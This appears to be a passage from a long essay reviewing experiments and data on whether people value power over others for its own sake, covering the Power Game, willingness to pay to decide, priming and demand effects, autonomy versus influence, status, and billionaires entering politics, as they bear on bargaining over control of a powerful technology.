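Pikulina and Tergiman classified the 178 players who paid at every price up to some limit and never above it. Of these, 48% never gave up any money. About 28% paid to set their partner's earnings in the first part of the experiment but never paid for the same outcomes in the second, so they seem to have valued power alone. Another 4.5% paid in both parts but paid more in the first, which suggests that they cared about both power and what their partner received.

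About 32% of the players valued power. The paper's figure of 36% for people with preferences about power includes 4% who disliked it. Among all 288 players, including the inconsistent ones, 25% valued power alone.

Players who valued power alone were willing to pay an average of $1.08 for it. More than half would pay at least $1.25, or about a tenth of what they could have kept. They were not consistently kind or cruel. They gave their partners $9.91 on average, but in two rounds where they kept the same $12.30, only 41% chose the same amount for the partner both times, compared with 97% of players who cared about other people's earnings.

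Russell wrote that a man who wants power as an end chooses his objective by whether he can achieve it. These players behaved much like that. Such a person would be hard to satisfy with a policy concession, because she wants no particular policy. However, most people have no particular aim for what an anonymous student earns, and the same players might have had firm aims if the decision had concerned their town or their employer.

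### What people were paying for

Pikulina and Tergiman changed the game in three ways to find out which features of power people liked. They lowered the maximum a player could give, replaced the partner with a charity, and had a computer draw the partner's earnings at random if the player paid.

| Version of the game | Consistent players | Valued power alone | Average price they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
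| Player sets a person's earnings, $0 to $16.30 | 178 | 27.5% | $1.08 |
| Player sets a person's earnings, $0 to $12.30 | 48 | 20.8% | $0.60 |
| Player sets a charity's receipts, $0 to $16.30 | 50 | 4.0% | $0.25 |
| Computer draws a person's earnings, $0 to $16.30 | 47 | 2.1% | $0.75 |

The percentages in the last two rows represent two people and one person, respectively. The charity version offered the same number of options as the original, so people in the original were not simply paying for the pleasure of having a choice. Almost nobody was willing to pay in the computer version, where paying still changed what happened to a player's partner but didn't let the player decide the outcome.

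To keep players from paying just to have something to do, the researchers made those who refused type a few meaningless characters. In an earlier version with 292 players, those who refused chose their own earnings instead, and a substantial share still paid for power. People who valued power were no more likely than the others to say that something had confused them.

A better objection is that the player has some power even in the later choice, where she decides which of two amounts her partner gets. She has more power in the first part of the game, so the experiment shows that some people will pay for more power over a stranger, but not that they will pay to have some power rather than none.

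### Choosing between outcomes that seem equally good

In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) compared having power with having none. They recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico.

Each participant first made ten choices about the earnings of two strangers. One option always gave each stranger 2,000 points. The second option gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other an amount that the computer adjusted until the participant liked both options equally. For example, a participant might like 3,000 points for one stranger and 1,600 for the other exactly as much as 2,000 each.

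The participant then saw the same two options again, with two new strangers. She could choose an option herself, usually at a price, or let another participant choose. She had no reason to care which option the other person picked, because she thought them equally good and her own earnings didn't depend on the choice. She also had no audience to impress. If she still paid to choose, she valued making the decision herself.

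The method worked for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4% would pay to decide, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to avoid deciding. Those who wanted to decide gave up an average of 8.2% of their 2,000 points, and those who wanted to avoid deciding gave up 4.7%. The results were nearly the same among the 1,005 people whose first ten choices were perfectly consistent, though slightly more of them were indifferent.

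The newer experiment is closer to the dispute over the powerful technology than the Power Game is, because someone else decides if the participant does not. In the Power Game, a player who refused to pay left her partner with $12.30. The price in the newer experiment may therefore include some reluctance to let another person decide, as well as pleasure in deciding. In a real dispute, either feeling would make a party hold out for control.

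If people from this sample were paired at random and had to settle who was in charge, both would pay for the position in only about 17% of pairs. In the rest, at least one person would be happy to let the other decide, or would even pay for that. This is encouraging, but people in positions of power aren't chosen at random.

### The people who pay

People who paid to decide cared less about equality. Someone who only wanted to maximise the strangers' total earnings would pay about 33 points more, on average, than someone who insisted that neither stranger should get less than under an equal split. Those who paid were also more favourable to army rule and to strong leaders who ignore parliament and elections, and less favourable to democracy. They scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of how much a person likes some groups to stand above others. Gomez-Martinez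 and Herz found these associations after allowing for age, income, education and personality, though most are fairly weak.

If this pattern extends to real positions of power, the people who most enjoy being in charge may also be the least inclined to share what they control. That would weaken the abundance argument, which depends on whoever ends up in charge leaving everyone else a decent share. But dividing a few pounds between strangers is very different from dividing the proceeds of a new technology, and the survey can't show whether a taste for power leads people to authoritarian views or the other way round.

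Gomez-Martinez and Herz also asked participants whether people can get rich only at the expense of others, or whether wealth can grow so that there is enough for everyone. The answers were unrelated to how much participants paid to decide. So believing that wealth is fixed did not explain who wanted power, and persuading people that wealth can grow would presumably not have made them want power less.

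They weren't more interested in politics than other people either. In the full sample they were slightly less interested, though this difference disappeared among the most consistent participants. Perhaps some people who like deciding for others avoid politics and satisfy the wish as head teachers or football referees, but the experiment didn't test this.

Older participants paid more, with a gap of about 40 points between a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old. This fits Russell's remark about well-to-do ladies and their servants. But the experiment didn't follow the same people as they aged, and most participants have presumably never had servants.

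Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their power motives. Those who paid to decide scored higher on it, but the link almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for personality and background. The researchers suggest that the questionnaire mixes the desire for power with the desire for things it brings, such as prestige, which their experiment had removed. If they are right, this is another reason why neither surveys nor story scores can replace measuring what people will pay for power.

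### Buying options and leaving them unused

The economist Moira Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let people choose how much power to buy. In her game, as in the Power Game, a player and a partner start with $12.30 each. The player can spend any amount up to $2 on the power to raise or lower her partner's earnings, and the more she spends, the more she can change them. In one round, each dollar she spends lets her change them by up to $4.

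If the player spends $1 in that round, she can set her partner's earnings anywhere from $8.30 to $16.30. If she then picks $14.30, she has bought twice the power she needed, because 50 cents would have been enough. A player who only wanted her partner to have $14.30 would have kept the other 50 cents. Gidseg found that players often bought more power than they used.

She sorted players into four types by what they did with their power over eleven rounds.

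| Type | Share of players | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Raised the partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once |
| Benevolent | 28% | Raised the partner's earnings and never lowered them |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once or never |
| Malevolent | 10% | Lowered the partner's earnings and never raised them |

The names describe how players treated their partners, but the players' motives are less obvious. Gidseg tested those motives with a second game that was identical except that players paid to control their partner's "points" instead of money. The points appeared on the partner's screen at the end and were worth nothing. Many players spent as much on controlling them as on controlling real money.

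Some of the players who paid for power were benevolent. They liked being able to help, but they paid just as much when they could help nobody. Like McClelland's public-spirited managers, they might find it hard to hand over power to someone equally benevolent.

The malevolent players cared more about consequences, and those of them who had first played for money bought much less power over points. The capricious players bought the most options they never used, and on balance they helped their partners a little.

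It is odd that people would pay to control something worthless. They may enjoy having discretion over another person so much that the content hardly matters. But they may also have been playing with the numbers for fun, as they would in any other computer game, in which case we learn little about the desire for power from the experiment. The charity version of the Power Game counts against the second explanation, because players there could move numbers about for the same price, with real money attached, and hardly anyone did. But Gidseg's players could buy some power for as little as 5 cents, whereas the lowest positive price in the Power Game was 25 cents, so they may still have paid just for fun.

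Gidseg also varied what people knew about who was in charge. Some players knew that they held the power, while others knew only that they had an even chance of holding it. Some knew that their partner would later see exactly what they had done, while others knew that the partner would learn only that somebody had influenced his earnings. These differences didn't affect how the players behaved, so they don't seem to have been paying for recognition. However, recognition by one anonymous stranger is much less than fame, which might matter more to someone like a president.

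Gidseg's findings about which people want power conflict with those of Gomez-Martinez and Herz. Gidseg found that players who were more open to new experience or more agreeable spent more on power, and that no other trait she measured, including authoritarianism, reliably predicted behaviour. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found a link between wanting power and authoritarian attitudes, but none with the main personality traits. They measured authoritarianism by asking about forms of government, whereas Gidseg asked which qualities matter most in a child. Until someone resolves this conflict, it would be unwise to use personality tests to keep people who want power out of office.

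### Deciding and merely influencing

Not every experiment has found a taste for power. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) concluded that people value decision rights because they like to rely on themselves, not because they like power over others. If they are right, disputes over control could be easier to settle, since everybody can have some self-reliance.

Pikulina and Tergiman suggest that the results disagree because people who like power want to determine what happens to someone else, and a chance of affecting it is not enough for them. In an earlier version of the study by Ferreira and colleagues, participants could affect other people's earnings only with some probability, and they would not pay to do so. Participants in the Power Game also would not pay for power when the computer drew their partner's earnings.

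This seems plausible, but it depends heavily on the 47 consistent players in the computer version. If right, it supports Russell's proposal to divide power, because a job in which courts or colleagues can overrule every decision would attract fewer people who want power for its own sake. Sharing control would also appeal less to such people, since they might value half a say at much less than half the value of full control.

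People may also value power more once they have it. In one experiment with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money between herself and someone else, players who held the role of dictator asked for more money to give it up than other players would pay to get it. This gap doesn't prove that power is special, because people often do the same with ordinary possessions. Someone may want $7 for a coffee mug that he would never have bought for $4. A dictator also controls her own share of the money, so her asking price includes more than power over others. But if people do value power more once they have it, it will be harder to buy out someone who is already in charge than to pay a newcomer to stay away.

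### Pocket money and fortunes

All of these experiments used small sums, which makes it difficult to say anything about k, the strength of a party's taste for control in the bargaining model. For example, the 8.2% that Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants gave up was worth about 14 pence.

If the 2,000 points had been everything a participant owned, giving up 8.2% of them for control would imply a k of about 0.09. A party with such a weak desire for control would behave almost exactly like one that wanted only money. Faced with a thousandfold expansion that it risked losing, it would still fight only if its chance of winning was above 0.92. But the participants had incomes outside the experiment, and compared with £20,000 a year, 14 pence implies a k more than ten thousand times smaller.

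Neither figure measures what people would give up to control something important. A participant bought the right to make one decision about a few pounds for two strangers she would never meet. Someone who pays 14 pence for that might give up a great deal to run a country, or might not want to run one at all. The experiments show that k is above zero for a sizeable minority of people, but not how large it is.

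Even a tiny k would matter in the version of the model where material shares are guaranteed and fighting destroys nothing, but it would not matter once fighting destroys a noticeable part of what the parties own.

Similar choices occasionally arise in business, with higher stakes. In 1998, the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham planned what would have been the largest merger to date. Bartling and colleagues report that it failed because the top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what in the merged company. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired. The executives apparently gave up a very large deal to keep control, but most of the money at stake belonged to their shareholders. Each side may also have believed that the other would run the company badly, a reason that the laboratory designs remove.

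### Whether richer people pay less

None of these four experiments measured people before and after making them rich, but Gomez-Martinez and Herz asked about income, which allows a rough comparison. In the full sample, participants paid about 2 points less, out of 2,000, for each additional £10,000 of annual income. Among the most consistent participants, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

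This result is compatible with a desire for power that weakens with wealth and with one that doesn't. 14 pence means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so if both wanted power equally, the rich person should have been willing to pay more. Richer people paid the same or slightly less, perhaps because they wanted power less. Or people may treat the money in an experiment as separate from the rest of their finances, and give up a similar part of it whatever they earn.

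The amount people paid differed more between countries than between income groups. Mexicans paid on average more than three times as much as Americans, although Mexico is much poorer. However, the researchers chose the six countries partly because they differ in how much people accept hierarchy, so wealth is only one of several possible explanations.

There is even less evidence on whether power satisfies people. Pikulina and Tergiman had their players repeat the first part of the Power Game at the end of the session. Of those who had valued power alone, 82% fell into the same group again, and these players would pay almost as much as before, $1.17 compared with $1.24. This doesn't show that the desire for power never runs out, because the players had hardly had any power to satisfy it. Only one decision in the whole session counted, and players never found out whether it was one of theirs.

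### An experiment that would test satiation

Researchers could test whether wealth weakens the desire for power by measuring what people will pay to decide for others, giving a random half of them several years' income, and measuring everyone again a year later. The amounts alone would be misleading, because people who have just received a lot of money will pay more for almost anything. In the bargaining model, a party whose k stays the same gives up the same fraction of its consumption for control, however rich it becomes. If the people who received the money offered a smaller fraction than before, their desire for power would have weakened relative to their desire for other things.

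The researchers should also ask how much people would pay for something unrelated, such as a concert ticket. If the windfall made people offer ten times as much for the ticket but only twice as much for power, power would have become less important to them, even though they offered more for it. The experiment would cost less in a poor country, where a few thousand dollars can be several years' income.

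Testing whether power satisfies people would take longer. Researchers could give randomly chosen participants real authority for a year, such as setting the weekly bonuses of one, ten or a hundred volunteers, while keeping the participants' own pay fixed. Each week, the researchers would tell participants the effects of their decisions. Every month, they would ask each participant how much they would pay for authority over one more person, and how much they would have to be paid to give up the authority they already had.

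If Russell was right, the price people will pay for control over one more person should stay high or rise as they get used to being in charge. If power satisfies people completely, both that price and the price they demand to give up control should fall towards zero. If the desire works like hunger, as Atkinson and Birch's theory suggests, people would pay little to add a hundred-and-first volunteer but demand a lot to give up the hundred they had. To check that people weren't just reluctant to give up anything they owned, the researchers would need to give some of them another benefit, such as a parking space, and see whether they were just as reluctant to give that up.

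## Psychological experiments: what holding power does, and what satisfies the wish for it

Psychologists have mostly studied power through experiences that last only minutes. Some have looked at how power changes what people do, and others at what makes people want it less. Both questions matter in a dispute over control. If power makes people bolder and less attentive to others, someone who promised to share control may feel differently about the promise once she is in control. If something other than power satisfies the wish for power, a settlement could offer that instead.

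### The approach theory of power

In 2003, the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed a theory of what power does to people. They defined power, according to Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by providing or withholding resources or by punishing them. Their theory is roughly this:

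1. Powerful people have more rewards within reach, and fewer people can interfere with them or punish them.
2. They therefore think more about what they could gain than about what could go wrong. They tend to be in a good mood, judge quickly and act on their wishes. Psychologists call this "approach".
3. Powerless people depend on others and have more to fear. They watch for threats, think harder about what other people want, and hold back. Psychologists call this "inhibition".

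An employee of the engineering firm who feels hot may wonder whether anyone would mind if she opened a window, while the owner just opens it.

In a later review, the psychologist Ana Guinote wrote that power makes people want things more, and makes them more ready to think, speak and act in areas they consider important. If one of those areas is power, holding it should strengthen the wish for it, as Russell believed. But the theory doesn't predict what powerful people will want. A head teacher might work harder for better exam results than an ordinary teacher does, and have no wish to run a second school.

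People's existing aims also affect how they use power. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes a 2001 experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh in which students divided work between themselves and people who weren't there. Students who tended to see relationships as exchanges gave more work to the absent people, while those who felt responsible for others took more themselves. This difference resembles McClelland's distinction between personalized and socialized power.

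### Moving the fan, drawing the E, supervising the workers

Adam Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Joe Magee published three experiments on power and action in 2003. In the first, people who had held power in a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack than those who had lacked power.

The second experiment used power priming, in which participants recalled an episode of having or lacking power. A fan was blowing cold air in their faces, and those who had recalled having power were more likely to move it, as Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) recount in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. In the third experiment, recalling power made people more likely to act in a social dilemma, whether the action helped or harmed the group. These results suggest that power makes people act more, but not that it makes them selfish.

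In a 2006 study, Galinsky and three colleagues asked people to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people less likely to adopt another person's perspective. But MacLellan also describes an experiment by Overbeck and Park in which people playing professors and students exchanged emails about a meeting. The "professors" remembered more of the exchange, perhaps because they felt more responsible for it.

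Neither experiment involved a dispute between equals. Feenstra and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on how powerful people attend to others and found that it had focused mainly on their attention to people with less power or unspecified power. Powerful people who take little notice of subordinates may still watch rivals closely.

In 1972, David Kipnis studied self-serving behaviour by having 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated task. Half of the students could raise or cut the workers' pay or transfer them, while the other half could only persuade. Supervisors with these powers relied on persuasion in 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. They rated their workers lower than the other supervisors did, and were more likely to attribute the workers' efforts to outside causes such as pay. 35% of them wanted to meet the worker for a coffee, compared with 79% of the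 supervisors without these powers.

With 14 people in each group, those percentages represent 5 and 11 supervisors. If the powers made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. When MacLellan repeated the experiment for an undergraduate thesis, supervisors hardly ever used their powers, and having them had no obvious effect on how they rated the workers. His pilot included only 28 attempts at leadership, too few to overturn Kipnis's result, but it doesn't support that result either.

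### Participants who guess the hypothesis

A basic weakness of power priming is that participants may guess what the researchers expect and respond accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. For example, someone who has just written about having power over a colleague may adjust her answer when asked how many risks she takes. This problem could affect much of the field. A review of 399 experiments on the consequences of power, covering work up to 2015, found that 54% of the manipulations used priming.

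Several effects have also shrunk or disappeared when other researchers retested them. The best-known case is power posing, in which people adopt an expansive posture to feel powerful. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) reports that replications found an effect only on how powerful people said they felt, and none on risk-taking or the stress hormone cortisol.

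In a 2009 experiment with 113 participants, Lammers, Stoker and Stapel compared influence over others with freedom from others' influence, and found that both kinds of power made people readier to act. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* describes a second attempt, with 295 participants, that found no such effect. People with influence again stereotyped others less than people with freedom did, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the effects were considerably smaller than in the original.

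Lammers, Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky defended the recall method in 2017. They suggested it works only for people who find the memory easy to retrieve, since someone who has to search hard for an occasion when she had power may conclude she isn't powerful. In one experiment, 146 people imagined a landlord asking them to move out as soon as possible and said how quickly they would go. In another, 100 people said how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late. Recalling power made people more defiant and more accepting of speeding if they had found the memory easy to retrieve. If they had found it hard, the effect tended to reverse.

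But on average, recalling power had no significant effect on either outcome in these samples. Lammers and colleagues also asked how easy the memory had been to recall only after measuring the outcome, so people's responses on the outcome measure could have influenced their ratings of ease. To address this, they ran a further experiment with 202 people, making recall easy by asking for two memories or hard by asking for eight. They report that ease mattered there too, though this experiment measured how confident people felt rather than what they did.

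### Control over fifty cents

Khademi and colleagues compared priming with real control in a study of 1,632 people recruited on MTurk. Half did the recall task. The others joined groups in which one person, the allocator, divided five lottery tickets among five receivers. Each ticket had a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar. The allocator could not keep any tickets, and an observer only saw the result. The instructions never mentioned power.

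Afterwards, the participants picked what they thought the researchers were studying from a list of 18 relationships, and said what the hypothesis might be. The table shows how many gave the correct answer, that power increases risk-taking. Before measuring their appetite for risk, the researchers had asked the people in the right-hand column how powerful they felt, a common way of checking that a manipulation has worked.

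| How people got power | Not asked how powerful they felt | Asked how powerful they felt |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled an episode | 33% | 46% |
| Divided or observed lottery tickets | 7% | 32% |

These figures probably overstate the problem, because the list may have suggested the hypothesis to people who had not thought of it. When the researchers simply asked what the study was about, only 11% of the recall group and 3% of the ticket group mentioned power or risk. The quarter of the recall group who said they had done such a task before guessed correctly 47% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

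Power had hardly any effect on risk-taking. People with power rated themselves 0.17 points more willing to take risks on a seven-point scale, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Power had no significant effect in two tasks where risk could cost them money. In one, they earned more by pumping up a digital balloon but lost what they had earned on it if it burst. In the other, they chose between a lottery and a sure payment.

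Khademi and colleagues also expected power to have a larger effect on risk-taking when participants could more easily guess the hypothesis. A direct comparison of the methods did not strongly support this. Their study therefore shows that participants often guess the hypothesis, but it does not establish that guessing produced the earlier findings.

Control over tickets worth 50 cents in total changed how powerful people felt, although one could object that stakes this small should not be expected to change their behaviour. In a pre-test, allocators rated their power at 5.24 out of 7 and observers at 2.56, a wider gap than between people who recalled having power and people who recalled lacking it. A brief feeling of power seems easy to produce and seems to have little effect on what people do with their own money, though years of command might still have a large effect.

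### Leaders who can enrich themselves

Sturm and Antonakis called for experiments that give people real power with real stakes. Studies of actual managers and politicians make it hard to tell whether power corrupts, because if corrupt people are more likely to seek power, the powerful will be more corrupt than average even if power changes no one. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who will be in charge.

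Antonakis had already done such an experiment with Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and François Pralong. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, published in 2015, leaders decided how much money they and their followers would receive. They could choose what was best for the group, or earn more themselves while reducing the group's total. Leaders with more followers or more options to choose from were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. In a second study, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not keep them from behaving badly as time went on. The leaders who behaved worst had a lot of power and had started with high testosterone, although findings about hormones and power have often not held up in later studies.

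Having more options may corrupt a leader, or it may only let him do what he already wanted. The change over time is better evidence that holding power affects people, though some leaders may have needed a while to see how much they could take. The critics of priming overlap with the people who ran this experiment. Zehnder worked on both the criticism and the experiment, and Antonakis co-wrote the critique that called for such designs.

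This evidence gives more support to the claim that power encourages people to serve themselves than to the claim that it makes them take risks, because an experiment with money at stake supports only the first. It is hard to draw firm conclusions about perspective-taking because the forehead experiment relied on priming.

If the result about self-enrichment extends to larger prizes, the promises in the bargaining model are even less reliable. A party might sincerely intend to share the proceeds of the technology while negotiating, but it will have held power for a while before it has to pay, and that could change its intentions. Its rival would have to worry about how power will change that party as well as what the party wants now.

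None of these experiments measured whether people wanted more power after they had held some. A leader who takes extra money from his followers might happily give up the job once he had enough money.

### Wanting to be free of the boss

*To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) reports nine studies of the desire for power in Europe, the United States and India, some experimental and some correlational. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, while experiencing it as influence over others made no difference. People's desire for power fell when they gained autonomy, but not when they gained influence. The researchers concluded that people want power "to control their own fate".

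An engineer at the firm might apply to become head of her department because the present head checks every line of her drawings. If the owner told him to leave her alone, she might withdraw her application. If the owner gave her two trainees to supervise instead, she would still want the job, because the head would still be checking her drawings.

*Power within the organisation* (2016), by the consultancy Impact International, summarises results showing that people chose a promotion about 2.5 times as often when it offered autonomy as when it offered influence. But influence at work usually brings responsibility for other people's mistakes, so some people who turned it down may have liked the idea of being in charge but disliked the extra trouble.

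Some people may also have hidden a wish to rule, as they may have in the surveys of values. In the experiments where people could pay for power, a sizeable minority paid to decide for strangers even when their own outcome did not depend on it, which autonomy can't explain. So the explanation Lammers and colleagues give, autonomy, probably holds for most people but not for everyone.

We would expect influence not to reduce the desire for power if people had no desire for influence, but also if they had one that no amount of influence could satisfy. An average could also hide a mix of people who wanted more influence after having some and people who had had enough. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to follow individuals, ideally those who had wanted to be in charge from the start.

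### Influence without freedom

Many people seek authority because they expect it to make them freer. Leach, Weick and Lammers tested whether it does in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* They asked 298 university students to describe an event in which they had controlled other people, had no control over others, had been free from others' control, or had been under it, or to describe a trip to the grocery shop as a neutral comparison. The students then rated how much control they had over others and over what happened to themselves. The researchers combined these answers with those of 498 people from earlier experiments, including 205 Americans and 181 Indians from two of the nine studies above.

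Participants did not report significantly more autonomy in events where they controlled others than in events where they had no control over others, or when they were buying groceries, although the researchers had expected them to feel freer. They reported 0.70 standard deviations less autonomy than in events where nobody controlled them. They felt clearly more autonomous only compared with events where someone else controlled them, by 1.41 standard deviations.

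Results were similar in a survey of 266 students. Those who felt they had influence over others also tended to feel in control of their own lives, but the correlation was only 0.21. It was strongest among students who felt they had little of either, and mostly disappeared among those who felt they had a lot.

If these results hold outside universities, a promotion can help someone with a bullying boss because she no longer has to obey him. But a manager who already decides how to spend her day gains no freedom from managing more people. If she wants power only for freedom, each promotion will disappoint her, and she may conclude that she needs a bigger one. She would then keep seeking more power without end, although she doesn't enjoy it and would be content with something else. Hobbes thought people would do this for safety, and they could do the same for freedom.

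### Power and choice as substitutes

In *Power and choice* (2011), Botti, Inesi and colleagues argued from six experiments that power over others and choice in one's own life both satisfy a need for personal control, so people who lack one want more of the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *We've Got to Have It Under Control* describes one experiment, in which people who had thought about being powerless favoured a shop that offered fifteen versions of a product over one with a smaller selection.

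Choosing a shop has little to do with who runs a country, but the substitution also worked in the other direction. The society's press release, *It's All About Control*, reports that people with plenty of choice did not strive as much for power. This is promising for the abundance argument, because a fortune lets someone choose where to live, whom to work with and whether to work at all.

The researchers also found that once people had enough control from one source, adding the other made much less difference. A prosperous shopper today already has the fifteen options, and may have passed the point at which more choice reduces her desire for power. If so, most of the calming effect of abundance would come from lifting people out of poverty, and a further thousandfold expansion would add little.

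The two sets of experiments partly conflict. If power over others can replace personal choice, it should satisfy people at least partly, yet Lammers and colleagues found that gaining influence left the desire for power as strong as before. The recall task may explain this, because people who remember having power usually remember both influencing others and being free to do as they liked. "Power" in the choice experiments may therefore have included a good deal of autonomy. Alternatively, as the results of Leach and colleagues suggest, influence may restore a feeling of control to people who lack it and do little for people who already have it.

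These papers are not independent, because Galinsky helped write the 2003 experiments on action, the 2011 paper on choice, the 2016 paper on autonomy and the 2017 defence of priming. Leach and colleagues repeated the recall task with new participants, and their results support the distinction between influence and autonomy. But they did not measure how much anyone wanted power, so they did not test whether autonomy reduces the wish for it. The best outside support is a 2006 study by van Dijke and Poppe, in which people who could increase either their autonomy or their influence also tended to choose autonomy.

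### The wish for status

By contrast, Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020), in *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive*, found that having high status makes people want status more. If the same were true of power, people would become harder to satisfy as they gained more of it.

Status and power over others often go together, but people get them differently. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. A tyrant can force people to pay taxes and even to applaud, but he can't force them to admire him. So a person who cares about status has a reason to treat others well, while one who cares only about power may not.

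Experiments on how power and status affect behaviour have produced conflicting results. Sturm and Antonakis cite a study by Blader and Chen in which status was associated with treating others more fairly and power with treating them less fairly. But *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power increased helping more than status did when helping brought the helper no extra status. Since power and status have different effects, and researchers don't yet agree on how they differ, it would be risky to assume that power strengthens the wish for power just because status strengthens the wish for status.

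The wish for status seems to be one of Keynes's relative needs. Anderson and Hildreth (2016) argued in *Striving for superiority* that people want more respect than others receive, not just respect. In their laboratory experiment with 226 people, participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did. However, people can belong to several groups and look for admiration in whichever one suits them. A mediocre engineer may be the best cellist in the local orchestra, but she is still subject to a government's decisions whichever groups she joins.

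Someone with a stronger wish for status may also just want to keep the status they have. A famous surgeon may care intensely about her reputation because she could lose it, yet have no interest in being famous outside her field.

### Abundance and the people who still want power

The findings on autonomy and status conflict less than they appear to. Lammers and colleagues found that freedom reduces the wish for power and that influence does not. Anderson and colleagues studied status, a different relative good, and found that having it makes people want it more. Someone could become calmer when her boss stops interfering and more ambitious when her colleagues start to admire her. Neither result suggests that getting command over others would satisfy people who want it.

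If most people want power for the sake of autonomy, wealth could remove much of the competition for it, because people who can afford to quit don't need a promotion to escape a bad boss. But those still competing would be more likely to enjoy giving orders. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 people in a large company want to run it, 200 because they want to stop taking orders and 50 because they enjoy giving them. If everyone became rich enough to leave, the 200 might lose interest, leaving 50 contenders who all enjoy giving orders, compared with a fifth of the original group. Some people also seek high office to pursue a policy, and they would presumably still apply.

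Money also frees people from some kinds of control more than others. It can let an employee quit her job, but it can't free her from a state whose army obeys someone else. So in the dispute over a powerful technology, even a rich party that cares only about its own autonomy would need something like Drexler's defensive systems. The office workers in these studies could have autonomy without power partly because laws and customs already protected them.

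The participants were also very different from the people who would conduct such a dispute. Most were students or people doing small jobs online. Of the 298 students in the study of influence and autonomy, 243 were women, and the average age was 19. A student who recalls having power over somebody may be thinking of a younger brother or a school sports team. We may learn a good deal from her memory about why ordinary people want a promotion, but much less about someone who has spent twenty years trying to reach the top and has had plenty of autonomy for most of that time.

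## The record of billionaires and rulers

Billionaires already have most of what ordinary people want from a promotion. They can buy nearly anything, and they have no boss. If people wanted power only for money and autonomy, billionaires would have little reason to go into politics.

Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2023), in *Billionaire Politicians*, counted how many of the 2,072 people on Forbes magazine's 2017 list of billionaires had held or sought a formal political post by the end of 2020. They included ministers, members of parliament, governors, mayors, ambassadors and losing candidates, but not members of advisory boards. They also excluded 37 people who had gone into politics before they got rich. Forbes leaves out rulers such as Vladimir Putin, whose wealth nobody can separate from his office.

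They found 242 billionaire politicians, 11.7% of the list, and all but eight had held office. At least 89 more had informal roles, such as advising a campaign, and including them would bring the total to about 16%.

Krcmaric and colleagues compared billionaires with Americans in law, business, education and community activism, the fields that produce most politicians. Earlier research had found that fewer than 4% of people in these fields ran for office, even among those who had considered it. American billionaires enter politics about as often, with 3.7% having held or sought office. The rate for billionaires worldwide seems about three times as high, but that comparison sets billionaires from many countries against Americans only.

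Billionaires who enter politics mostly seek national office. Three-quarters of the posts they held or sought were national, and at least eight billionaires had been president or prime minister. They won 158 of the 198 direct elections they entered. Their focus on national office could mean that they want a lot of power, or just that they have enough money to skip local politics. Some of the posts also bring more status than power. An ambassador, for example, has a grand title but carries out somebody else's policy. Truthdig's *The Global Rise of the Billionaire Politician* describes one billionaire American ambassador, Tilman Fertitta, arriving in Venice on his superyacht.

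Oxfam's *Resisting the Rule of the Super-Rich* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 74 billionaires in office, or 3.6%. Both figures come from the same dataset, but Oxfam counted only people who held office at the time of the data, while Krcmaric and colleagues counted everyone who had ever held or sought it. Although the report came out in 2026, Oxfam dates the data to 2023, and Krcmaric and colleagues say their records stop in 2020.

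Oxfam concludes that billionaires are over 4,000 times more likely to hold office than ordinary people. The ratio is so large partly because few people hold office. There are only about 52,000 national political posts for six billion adults, so any group in which one person in a hundred held a post would have more than a thousand times the average rate.

### What billionaires want from politics

About 29% of billionaires in autocracies had held or sought office, compared with about 5% in democracies. Based on these rounded figures, roughly two-thirds of billionaire politicians came from autocracies, where office can protect a fortune.

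In China, more than a third of billionaires had held a political post, almost always in one of two national bodies that mostly approve what party leaders have already decided. Krcmaric and colleagues think they join for official approval and useful contacts. In Russia, a billionaire can show loyalty by taking a seat in parliament. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, once the richest man in the country, fell out with Putin, spent a decade in prison and lost most of his wealth. A billionaire who enters parliament to avoid the same fate wants to keep his money, and he may gain little power over others.

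The 5% in democracies are better evidence, because few of them risk losing their fortunes by staying out of politics. But they may want particular policies. Outside China, nearly three-quarters of the parties that billionaires represented were to the right of their country's median party on economic questions, as we would expect if billionaires wanted lower taxes. Tom Steyer was clearly not protecting his fortune when he ran for the American presidency promising to tax the rich, but like Baron Holstein he may have wanted power for the sake of a policy.

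Nearly 90% of billionaires never sought office. They may still have wanted power, since in a democracy they have easier ways to get it. About 12% of the billionaires on the list owned a stake in a media company. *The great power gap* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Oxfam's estimate that 100 billionaire families supplied one in every six dollars spent by candidates, parties and committees in the 2024 American elections. Elon Musk alone gave at least $132 million to help Donald Trump and his allies.

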